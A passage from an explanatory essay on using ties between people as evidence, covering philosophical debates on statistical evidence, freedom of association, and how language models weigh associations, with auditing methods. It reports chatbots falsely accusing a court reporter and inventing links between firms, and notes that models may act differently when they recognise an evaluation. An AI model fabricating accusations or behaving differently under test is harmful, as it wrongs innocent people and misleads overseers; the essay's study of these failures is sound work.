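4. Therefore, the tie cannot by itself justify penalising Ben.

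The first premise is widely accepted, but it covers only penalties. After Ben meets an infected person, a health service can ask him to stay at home without blaming him for anything. The second premise holds for most ties in a police database, but not when the tie is part of the offence, as when Ben knowingly sends Ana money for a bomb.

The third premise is the most disputed, and philosophers and lawyers often test it with two imaginary cases. The law professor Charles Nesson described the first, the prison-yard case, in 1979. A distant witness sees 24 of 25 identically dressed prisoners kill a guard while the other one hides in a shed, and nobody can tell which prisoner hid. If prosecutors charge one of the 25 at random, he has a 96% chance of being guilty.

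The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed the gatecrasher case in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organiser sues one spectator at random for the price of a ticket. In a civil case, the organiser only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and the chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%. By the same reasoning, the organiser could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

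Most people think both the prisoner and the spectator should win. Yet courts convict people on eyewitness testimony, which may well be less than 96% reliable. If so, a court needs something more than a high probability.

In the earlier example of a city of 100,000 adults, Ben's chance of being guilty was only about 2%, even given his tie. That is low enough that penalising him would be wrong even without the third premise. The premise matters when a system is usually right, as Lavender would be if its reported error rate of 10% were accurate.

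### What the statistics might be missing

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the missing element is a causal link between the evidence and the particular act. A witness who says she saw a prisoner strike the guard normally says so because he did. The number of attackers in the yard has no such connection to any one prisoner. But motive can be evidence only if the causes of an act count as well as its effects, and in that case Ana's bad influence on Ben might also count. Thomson's account would then allow some weak evidence from ties.

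In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed asking instead whether the evidence is sensitive to the truth. Evidence against Ben is sensitive if it would probably have been different had he been innocent. The figure of 24 out of 25 fails this test because it is the same for the man who hid in the shed. They also connect the problem to incentives, since a prisoner gains nothing by refusing to join the attack if the court convicts everyone in the yard.

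Sensitivity may be too strict as a general test of good evidence. The philosopher Ernest Sosa describes a person who drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it has reached the basement. The belief is reasonable, even though the person would still hold it if the bag had got stuck.

Other philosophers, including Rima Basu and Sarah Moss, argue that moral stakes affect what people are justified in believing. On this view, an officer needs more evidence to believe that Ben is a criminal than to believe that his car is blue, because mistaking him for a criminal would wrong him. Moss argues that people often have a moral duty to consider that someone may be an exception to the statistics. This view does not easily explain why the verdict against the spectator at the rodeo still seems unfair when the spectator stands to lose only the price of a ticket. Critics also reply that the harm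 a mistake would do should affect when officers act, not what they believe.

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejected the sharp distinction between statistical and individual evidence, arguing that all evidence depends on generalisations. A jury believes an eyewitness, for example, because people who see something clearly from nearby are usually right about it. On Schauer's view, a tie should be judged by how well it predicts guilt, though he accepted that a society may have good reasons to reject some accurate generalisations, such as those based on race.

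### Business partners and brothers

Suppose Ana has committed fraud and Ben is either her business partner or her brother. The answers under these accounts differ depending on whether Ben chose his tie to her.

| Account | Business partner | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Present if they set up the business to commit the fraud | Absent from the family tie itself, which existed before the fraud |
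| Sensitivity to the truth | Some, if an honest person would probably have refused to join or left | None, because Ben would be her brother anyway |
| Moral stakes | High if Ben could lose his business or his liberty | At least as high, because he can do nothing to avoid the suspicion |
| Schauer | Depends on how often fraudsters' partners are also fraudsters | Depends on how often fraudsters' brothers are also fraudsters |

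Ben's choice of business partner is weak evidence about him if he did not know what Ana was doing, since an honest person would also stay in a crooked business until he found out. *Scales* required knowledge for the same reason, because a member who does not know about a group's crimes has not chosen to support them.

The Court's reasoning in *Pringle* can be understood as a claim about sensitivity, because the Court assumed that an innocent man would probably not have been in a dealer's car. Pringle's confession suggests that two innocent men were in the car with him. If offenders often mix with people who know nothing about their crimes, an unusual tie is less sensitive evidence than it seems.

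A prediction based on family can be more accurate than one based on friends or colleagues. In a long-running study of about 400 London boys and their families, about 6% of the families accounted for half of all convictions. Someone who looked only at predictive power might therefore suspect an offender's brother more than his business partner, although the brother did not choose the tie. The legal scholar David Wasserman objected in 1991 that relying on such statistics ignores a person's capacity to act differently from his associates.

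Schauer is right that a tie can be useful evidence even though it involves a generalisation. But an investigator looking at Ben would find it more useful to apply the sensitivity test and ask what the records would look like if he were innocent. He would still be Ana's brother and would probably still phone her, but his signature would probably not be on her false invoices.

### Freedom of association

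The ties that people choose tend to be better evidence under the first two accounts, but freedom of association exists to protect those same ties. If police count friendships against people, some people will end harmless friendships or avoid making them.

In the 1950s, Alabama tried to force the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil-rights organisation, to hand over its membership list. The NAACP argued that publishing the names would expose members to reprisals and discourage people from joining, according to the Free Speech Center. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the order was likely to restrain members' freedom of association. The Court did not require a measurement of how many people would leave.

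Surveys and interviews provide some evidence that people avoid contacts. In 2008, German law required phone companies to store call records for six months, and opponents of the law had the polling firm Forsa survey about 1,000 people. About half said they would avoid using the phone or email to contact a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor because of the records. About one in nine said they had already avoided using the phone or email on some occasion. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than past behaviour, and some people may have met the counsellor in person instead.

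*Mapping Muslims*, a 2013 report by civil-rights groups, drew on interviews with 57 American Muslims about police surveillance in and around New York. Some described avoiding mosques, student groups and political conversations. Their accounts show how surveillance can discourage people from associating, but the interviewees were not a random sample, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

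In a 2014 paper, Sarah Brayne used two large US surveys to compare people who had been stopped, arrested, convicted or imprisoned with people who had not. Those who had were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, which all keep formal records. She found no consistent difference for religious and volunteer groups, which suggests that people were avoiding records rather than other people. But people who have been arrested differ in many ways from those who have not, and statistical adjustments may not remove all of those differences.

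None of this research measures how many friendships people end because of a risk score. If scores have this effect, they will probably also become less useful for finding offenders. For example, Ana can stop phoning her accomplices and meet them in person, while her brother, who has nothing to hide, keeps calling her and stays in the records.

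## How an AI system should weigh association-based evidence

Language models now read many of the files that show ties between people. Some work as agents that search databases, open documents and run calculations before they answer. A propagation algorithm has a formula for how much suspicion passes from Ana to Ben, but a language model has none unless someone supplies one. When it reads that Ben shares Ana's address, it may describe him with more suspicion than the address supports.

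### Where language models meet ties between people

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, list 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years, some of which forces are already trying out. A model might summarise intelligence reports, fill in a risk assessment from an interview, or look for passages in witness statements that corroborate one another. They also identify 17 risks, such as a model adding a detail to a statement that makes a weak case look strong. Looking for corroboration is especially risky when the evidence is a tie between two people, because two witnesses who link Ben to Ana may both have heard it from the same neighbour.

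Banks have to check whether the news connects a customer with crime. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that searches the web for a name and reads the top ten results. It assesses whether each page describes this person, how negative the description is and how risky the person's reported activity is, then scores the person from 0 to 1. With each of three language models, people under US sanctions averaged at least 0.73 and computer scientists with many publications averaged at most 0.03.

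Computer scientists rarely appear in crime news, so this was an easy test. It doesn't show how the agent would score a defence lawyer, whose name regularly appears beside those of different defendants. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can merge people who share a name, gives old news the same weight as new, and produces scores that are not calibrated probabilities.

Police have also used AI agents to prepare evidence for other software. INTERPOL's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) describes a five-day operation in June 2026 in which officers extracted 108,076 facial images from material published by jihadist groups. AI agents helped to remove duplicates and poor-quality images, leaving 6,362 for face recognition, and trained staff checked the output. A face in such material could belong to a fighter,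 a hostage or a passer-by, so someone still has to establish how the person is connected to the group, if at all.

ELITE, the Palantir tool behind the US immigration raid that Laperruque describes, gives officers a confidence score for each target's address. It may not use a language model, but a wrong address would still lead officers to whoever lives there now.

### The court reporter whom a chatbot called a criminal

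Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on trials in Tübingen, Germany. When he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, the chatbot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a man who cheated widows. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the descriptions were of defendants whose cases he had covered. Copilot also gave out his full address and telephone number. The AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau* dates the incident to 16 August 2024.

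Bernklau thinks his own court reports caused the error, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. That is plausible, though nobody has published a technical explanation. His name appeared repeatedly beside descriptions of serious crimes, and a system that learns which words occur together can link him to those crimes without retaining the fact that he was reporting on them. If that happened here, every trial he covered made the false accusation more likely. heise online points out that lawyers and judges face the same risk.

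In one case, the AI system itself produced a tie that no source contained. Google's AI-written search summary described two related publishers as known for dubious practices and connected with certain other firms. In May 2026 a Munich court, LG München I (2026), found that none of the linked pages made that connection. The summary's first source was a law firm's warning about a different company, which did not mention the publishers. The court issued a preliminary injunction and treated the summary as Google's own statement, not as a list of other people's statements.

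### How well models reason over records

In real investigations nobody has a full list of correct answers, so researchers cannot easily count a model's mistakes. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Kierston & KierstonBench*, avoided this problem by simulating the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and the phone, bank, number-plate and government records they would leave behind. A model receives a question and some initial evidence, decides which records to request, and loses points for naming the wrong person.

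Most of the 16 models tested could not do the work and named people without support from the records. A few of the strongest solved most tasks and declined to name anyone when the evidence was too thin. But even these sometimes accepted a false account or a common assumption, and Semenov and Dorofeev conclude that none could replace an investigator. An agency that picks a cheap model to read thousands of files may therefore get many unsupported names.

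Following several ties is harder than following one. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested five models on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as ties, such as one between a drug and a gene. GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro did best on questions that required following several ties, but even they did markedly worse on these than on questions that required only one. Newer models may do better. A model that makes a mistake while following a chain of ties could describe Cara as Ana's friend when the two have never met.

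Models can also mistake repetition for confirmation. *LaunderBench* (2026) describes an agent that reports a founding date as "widely documented" even though every page giving the date traces back to one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Several strong models resist this error. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two models accepted far more false claims about invented people when three reports repeated a claim than when one made it, and they ignored a note that the copies shared a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note and accepted none of the false claims.

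A model that recognises that several reports share a source may still give them too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several reports of the same trial, and that being able to recognise the shared trial did not solve the problem. A police file can have the same problem when an arrest report, a gang card and an intelligence summary all repeat one officer's belief about Ana.

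Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured double counting by comparing models' answers with exact ones. They gave models six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight. When three reports were certain to agree with one another, they should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted them as about 2.9 independent reports.

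So the best models can do this calculation if they are told how the reports are related, but police files seldom include that information. The experiments also used reports about facts, not friendships with offenders. They did not measure how much a model's assessment of Ben changes when it reads that Ana is on a list, so an auditor would have to measure that separately.

### Naming the tie and tracing the record

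An AI system can avoid many of these errors if its instructions require it to handle each tie in a fixed order. It should first name the type of tie. "Linked to Ana" could mean that Ben is her accomplice, her brother, her victim or the journalist who covered her trial. These ties have very different likelihood ratios, and reporting on a trial is no evidence of having committed the crime. If the file does not show the type, the system should report the type as unknown, and nobody should add points to Ben's risk score for that tie.

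The system should then check how the tie got into the records. An officer may have seen Ben and Ana together, or software may have inferred a friendship from a shared router. If investigators collected Ben's details by listing everyone in Ana's phone, his being on the list doesn't set him apart from her other contacts, such as her dentist. Each tie should link to a dated record that states it. Checking for such a record would have caught the false connection in Google's summary.

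This step also protects against giving a claim too much weight because of an impressive heading. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models give a text different weight depending on its stated source, even when nothing confirms that source. A rumour could therefore count for more under the heading "police intelligence".

### Discounting for doubt about the associate

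Most systems treat Ana's label as certain, but it is only probably right. Suppose that 2% of people with a certain tie to a true offender are offenders themselves, compared with 0.1% of people with the same tie to anyone else. If *q* is the probability that Ana really is an offender, then

Ben's probability = *q* × 2% + (1 − *q*) × 0.1%

| Probability that the associate is an offender | Probability for the person tied to them |
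|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 87% | 1.75% |
| 50% | 1.05% |
| 2% | 0.14% |

The 87% is the share of people in the California audit whose CalGang listings the auditors did not reject, and it is probably generous. This discount barely changes Ben's result, lowering it from 2% to 1.75%.

The discount matters far more at the second hop. Ben is now about 2% likely to be an offender, so the system has to use 2% for *q* when it scores Cara, who knows only Ben. Her probability is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.14%, which is almost the same as if she knew nobody under suspicion. If an officer had entered Ben in a database because of Ana, and the system treated that entry as certain, it would give Cara 2%, which is more than 14 times too high.

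The calculation assumes that Ana affects Cara's probability only through Ben, which is false if Cara also has a one-hop tie to Ana. The system must also check why Ana has her label. If officers listed her partly because they saw her with Ben, the system must remove the effect of that sighting from her probability before using it as evidence against him. Otherwise, it will count the tie between them twice.

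### Counting overlapping ties once

With these figures, the starting odds are 1:999 and a tie to a true offender has a likelihood ratio of about 20. Suppose that Ben and Ana share a flat, and that the file also lists their shared internet connection and frequent calls. Each of these ties has a ratio of 20 when taken alone. For simplicity, assume that Ana's label is certain.

A system that treats the three ties as independent multiplies 20 × 20 × 20 and gets 8,000. Ben's odds become 8,000:999, or a probability of 89%. But people who live together nearly always share an internet connection and call each other. If living together fully explains the other two ties, Ben's probability is still 2%.

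Most overlaps are partial. Shao and colleagues cite a standard formula for *k* sources whose errors have correlation *ρ* with each other:

number of independent sources they are worth = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Raising the ratio of 20 to that power gives a rough result for Ben's three ties.

| Correlation between the ties | Worth in independent ties | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 89% |
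| 0.3 | 1.88 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% |

The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve. For the yes-or-no reports in the experiment, the exact values in the two middle rows were slightly lower, at 1.70 and 1.27. Either way, the result depends heavily on the correlation, which police departments rarely measure.

Without that measurement, a system should group ties that have a common cause and count each group once, using its most informative tie. This rule can reduce accuracy. When Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once, Opus and Sol gave worse answers when the reports were independent, because the rule discarded good evidence. Haiku's answers improved when the reports were strongly dependent and got worse when they were independent. For evidence against a person, some loss of accuracy is acceptable, since counting every tie separately can turn 2% into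 89%. An agency could relax the rule once it had measured how much a second tie adds among people whose guilt or innocence it knows.

Ties between two people can count as separate evidence if they have different causes. If Ben shares Ana's flat and his signature is also on her false invoices, living together does not explain why his signature is there.

Asking another AI agent for a second opinion doesn't necessarily add a source, because both agents may have read the same gang card. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* points out that agents sharing a model family or a database may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

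### The base rate and the innocent explanation

The system should set its starting probability to the base rate among people like Ben, before it considers his ties. The 0.1% above suits an offence that one person in 1,000 commits, and a rarer offence needs a lower starting probability. The base rate must not come from investigators' existing files, because those files cover people who were already under suspicion.

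*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally broke Bayes' rule, the odds calculation used here, when they updated estimates without first working through the problem. Models that reasoned at length computed the correct answers for problems with an exact solution, and with code they could closely approximate harder ones. An agency should therefore have the model extract the ties and a short program calculate the result. An auditor can then rerun the program.

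Next, the system should look for innocent explanations and for evidence that Ben is innocent. Case files contain mostly what investigators collected against someone, so a model that only summarises the file will repeat that imbalance. It can also list what an accomplice's records would contain and search for it. Suppose that 90% of Ana's accomplices received money from her, compared with 1% of her innocent acquaintances. If Ben's complete bank records show no such payment, the likelihood ratio is 10% ÷ 99%, or about 0.1, and the probability that he is an accomplice falls from 2% to about 0.2%. But if the agency never obtained his bank records, the absence of a payment in the file should not change that probability.

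Some agencies reportedly tell their staff to let a system's output override stronger evidence. Laperruque cites a statement by Representative Bennie Thompson about Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app used by immigration officers. According to Thompson, officials told his committee that officers may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies someone as a non-citizen. When stronger evidence is overridden in this way, it cannot be used to correct the system's mistakes.

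### Matching the conclusion to the action

A probability of 1.75% justifies some actions and not others. In the earlier insurance example, a second look at a claim was worthwhile above 1%, so an investigator could reasonably read Ben's file at 1.75%. Detention required about 91%. Cara's 0.14% does not justify even a second look. The system should therefore state whether the evidence reaches the threshold for the specific action the agency is considering. If a different department later wants to use the result for another purpose, it should have to make a new request.

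Wording can also overstate the evidence. "Ben is an associate of a gang member" presents a doubtful label and an unexplained contact as a fact about Ben's character, much as the Canadian police did when they described Maher Arar to US officials. A better sentence would be: "Ben phoned Ana four times in March; police listed her in 2024 because of a tattoo; nothing else in the file connects him with an offence." A reader can check each part of that sentence, and the next system to process it can determine how much weight to give the evidence.

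### Which ties should a system use?

If all evidence rests on generalisations, as Frederick Schauer argues, a system should use every tie that improves its predictions. The best argument for this is that ties are most useful where direct records are missing. In the corporate network that Iwata and colleagues studied, only 10% of software companies had a recorded incident, compared with 76% of airlines. The top-ranked tenth of software companies had 4.9 times the usual rate of incidents the following year, compared with 1.9 times for the top-ranked tenth of airlines. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because there is less room for a high multiple where incidents are already common. But a system that ignored ties would tend to keep focusing on people and companies that already had records, and the victims of undetected offenders would suffer as a result.

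If ties are removed from the software, an officer who knows that Ben is Ana's flatmate can still consider this, and may give it more weight than any model would, in a judgment nobody can audit. The condition that a tie must improve predictions is also stricter than it sounds, because the tie has to add information beyond the person's own record, and ties barely did so for Chicago's gunshot victims.

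Others would use ties only to decide where to look. Iwata and colleagues intend their scores for this purpose, and warn that a high score does not mean a company is a hidden offender and that a low one does not clear it. Under this rule, Ben's tie to Ana could lead an investigator to open his insurance claim, but the investigator would have to find evidence of fraud in the claim itself. The system could enforce the rule by deleting the tie from the file before it assesses what the investigator found. The tie would then help select claims to investigate without making an ambiguous invoice look like a forgery.

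The weakness of this approach is that investigating people can itself harm them. Robert McDaniel's neighbours became suspicious of him because police kept visiting, and Dutch parents lost their allowances while officials were still checking their papers. A reviewer who has only 20 seconds to check a lead may also treat it as a decision.

A third group would exclude some ties even if they predict well. The obvious candidates are family ties, attendance at a place of worship, membership of a lawful political group, and professional contact with defendants. People cannot choose their relatives, and they should not have to give up their religion or legal advice to keep a low score. A ban is easier to audit than a weight, because an auditor only has to check whether the data contain the forbidden tie. However, a ban on family ties achieves little if the system can still use a shared surname and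 address, and it would make fraud organised within families harder to find.

The right choice depends on what happens to the person. A bank deciding which of a thousand payments to review first can reasonably use any tie that improves the ranking, because the customer loses little and the review soon shows whether the tie was misleading. Where someone could lose their liberty, their income or their right to stay in a country, it is better to use ties only to direct inquiry, and to exclude some ties even from that. The argument for using every predictive tie seldom applies to policing, because police cannot easily test whether ties predict offending.

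### Tests an auditor can run

An auditor can find out how a system uses ties without seeing inside it, by changing one thing in the data, running the system again and comparing the results.

To learn how far a false label spreads, the auditor can flip a single seed from offender to non-offender and count the people whose scores change, especially those who cross the threshold for action. Repeating this for a few hundred randomly chosen seeds gives a typical figure and a worst case. The spread depends heavily on how many hops the system covers. In the corporate network that Iwata and colleagues used, the median company had six companies in its neighbourhood at one hop, 122 at two and 3,029 at three. Their cap on sampled neighbours limits the spread, but in a three-hop system without a cap, one false label could change thousands of scores.

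Removing one tie at a time shows how much a flag depends on each. If Ben's score falls below the threshold when the auditor deletes a shared wifi address, the officer should know that Ben would not have been flagged without it. With a language model, the auditor should run the file many times with the tie and many times without it, since the answer can vary even when the file stays the same.

Calibration by hop tests whether a system lowers its risk estimates enough with distance. The auditor groups people by their number of hops from the nearest seed, then compares each group's predicted share of offenders with the share that later checks find. If a system gives each of 5,000 people at two hops a 2% chance of being an offender, about 100 of them should be offenders. If a thorough check finds seven, the true rate is 0.14%, and the system's estimate for that group is about 14 times too high.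 The check must cover the whole group or a random sample of it, because investigating only the people with the highest scores would make the rate look too high.

The most direct test of a language model is to swap the labelled associate in a case file for a neutral one. In one version Ben shares a flat with Ana, a listed gang member, and in the other with Ana, who has no record. The rest of the file stays the same. The result may legitimately change, but by no more than the evidence supports. In the earlier example, a move from 0.1% to 1.75% would be right, while a move from "no concern" to "probably involved" would show that the model gives the tie too much weight. The auditor can also make Ana's lawyer or a court reporter the subject of the file, to see whether the model makes the mistake that Copilot made with Bernklau.

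Small changes to the same files can test for other errors. Pasting in the same report three times should not alter the result, and neither should changing the order of the evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the language models' probabilities of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence.

Test files should look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently. Semenov and Dorofeev removed every explicit sign of a test from what the models saw for this reason. An auditor also can't rely on asking a model whether a piece of reasoning is fair. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) found that two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged a hypothetical person harshly for the same kind of statistical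 reasoning they used themselves.

Finally, the auditor can track how often appeals succeed for each type of tie. If people flagged for a shared address win 60% of their appeals and people flagged for payments win 10%, the agency should look first at how it handles addresses. But the success rate is not the system's error rate, because many people with good grounds may never appeal, as probably happened with Israel's quarantine orders and CalGang's labels. The auditor should therefore also review a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

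### What notice and correction must reach

Ben can correct a mistake only if he knows about it. A useful notice would tell him which kind of tie the system used, when and how someone recorded it, and what the agency did as a result. It doesn't need to reveal Ana's criminal record, which may be wrong. If an ongoing investigation delays the notice, the agency should set a date for sending it.

Correcting the original record is not enough if the error has been copied elsewhere. In Bernklau's case, The Decoder reports that Microsoft removed the false statements but they came back within days. Prosecutors declined to bring charges because no real person had written the accusations. According to heise online, chatbot companies can block answers about a complainant, but OpenAI says a block would affect everything about the person, not only the false claim. Bernklau would then have lost the search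 results for his own journalism.

The Munich judgment places a clearer duty on the company. LG München I held that Google could have checked its summary against the pages it drew on without contacting anyone, and had failed to do so even after the publishers complained. Later versions of the summary warned readers not to confuse the publishers with a dubious firm of a similar kind. Such a warning can work better than deletion because it also corrects readers who saw the false version.

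Corrections most often miss people whom a system scored through someone else's label. Suppose police withdraw Ana's label after finding that an officer misheard her. Ben's probability should fall from 1.75% to about 0.1%, and the insurer no longer has a reason for a second look. But Ben cannot know that Ana's record has changed, and in most databases nothing connects her correction to his score. Dutch officials similarly left the childcare agency's clients under suspicion when they closed the file on the agency.

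To prevent this, a system has to store the labels and ties behind every score, so that when an agency withdraws a label, the system can find everyone whose score depended on it, however many hops away, and recalculate their scores. The agency should send the new score to everyone who received the old one and reopen any decision the old score influenced. Once the agency withdraws the gang label, a note that Ben "associates with a gang member" is no longer evidence of what he did. If an investigator has meanwhile found Ben's signature on a false invoice, the signature is still evidence, whatever a court decides about how the investigator came to look.

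Language models make this harder because they turn records into prose. A summary that calls Ben "a known gang associate" is no longer linked to Ana's label, so the sentence remains when the label is deleted, and a model that later reads the summary may treat it as a new, independent source. Each such sentence should cite the records it is based on, and the agency should rewrite the summary whenever one of those records changes. A company that has trained a model on the old files should also rerun the swap test with Ben's real name, to check whether the model still connects him with Ana when the file no longer does.
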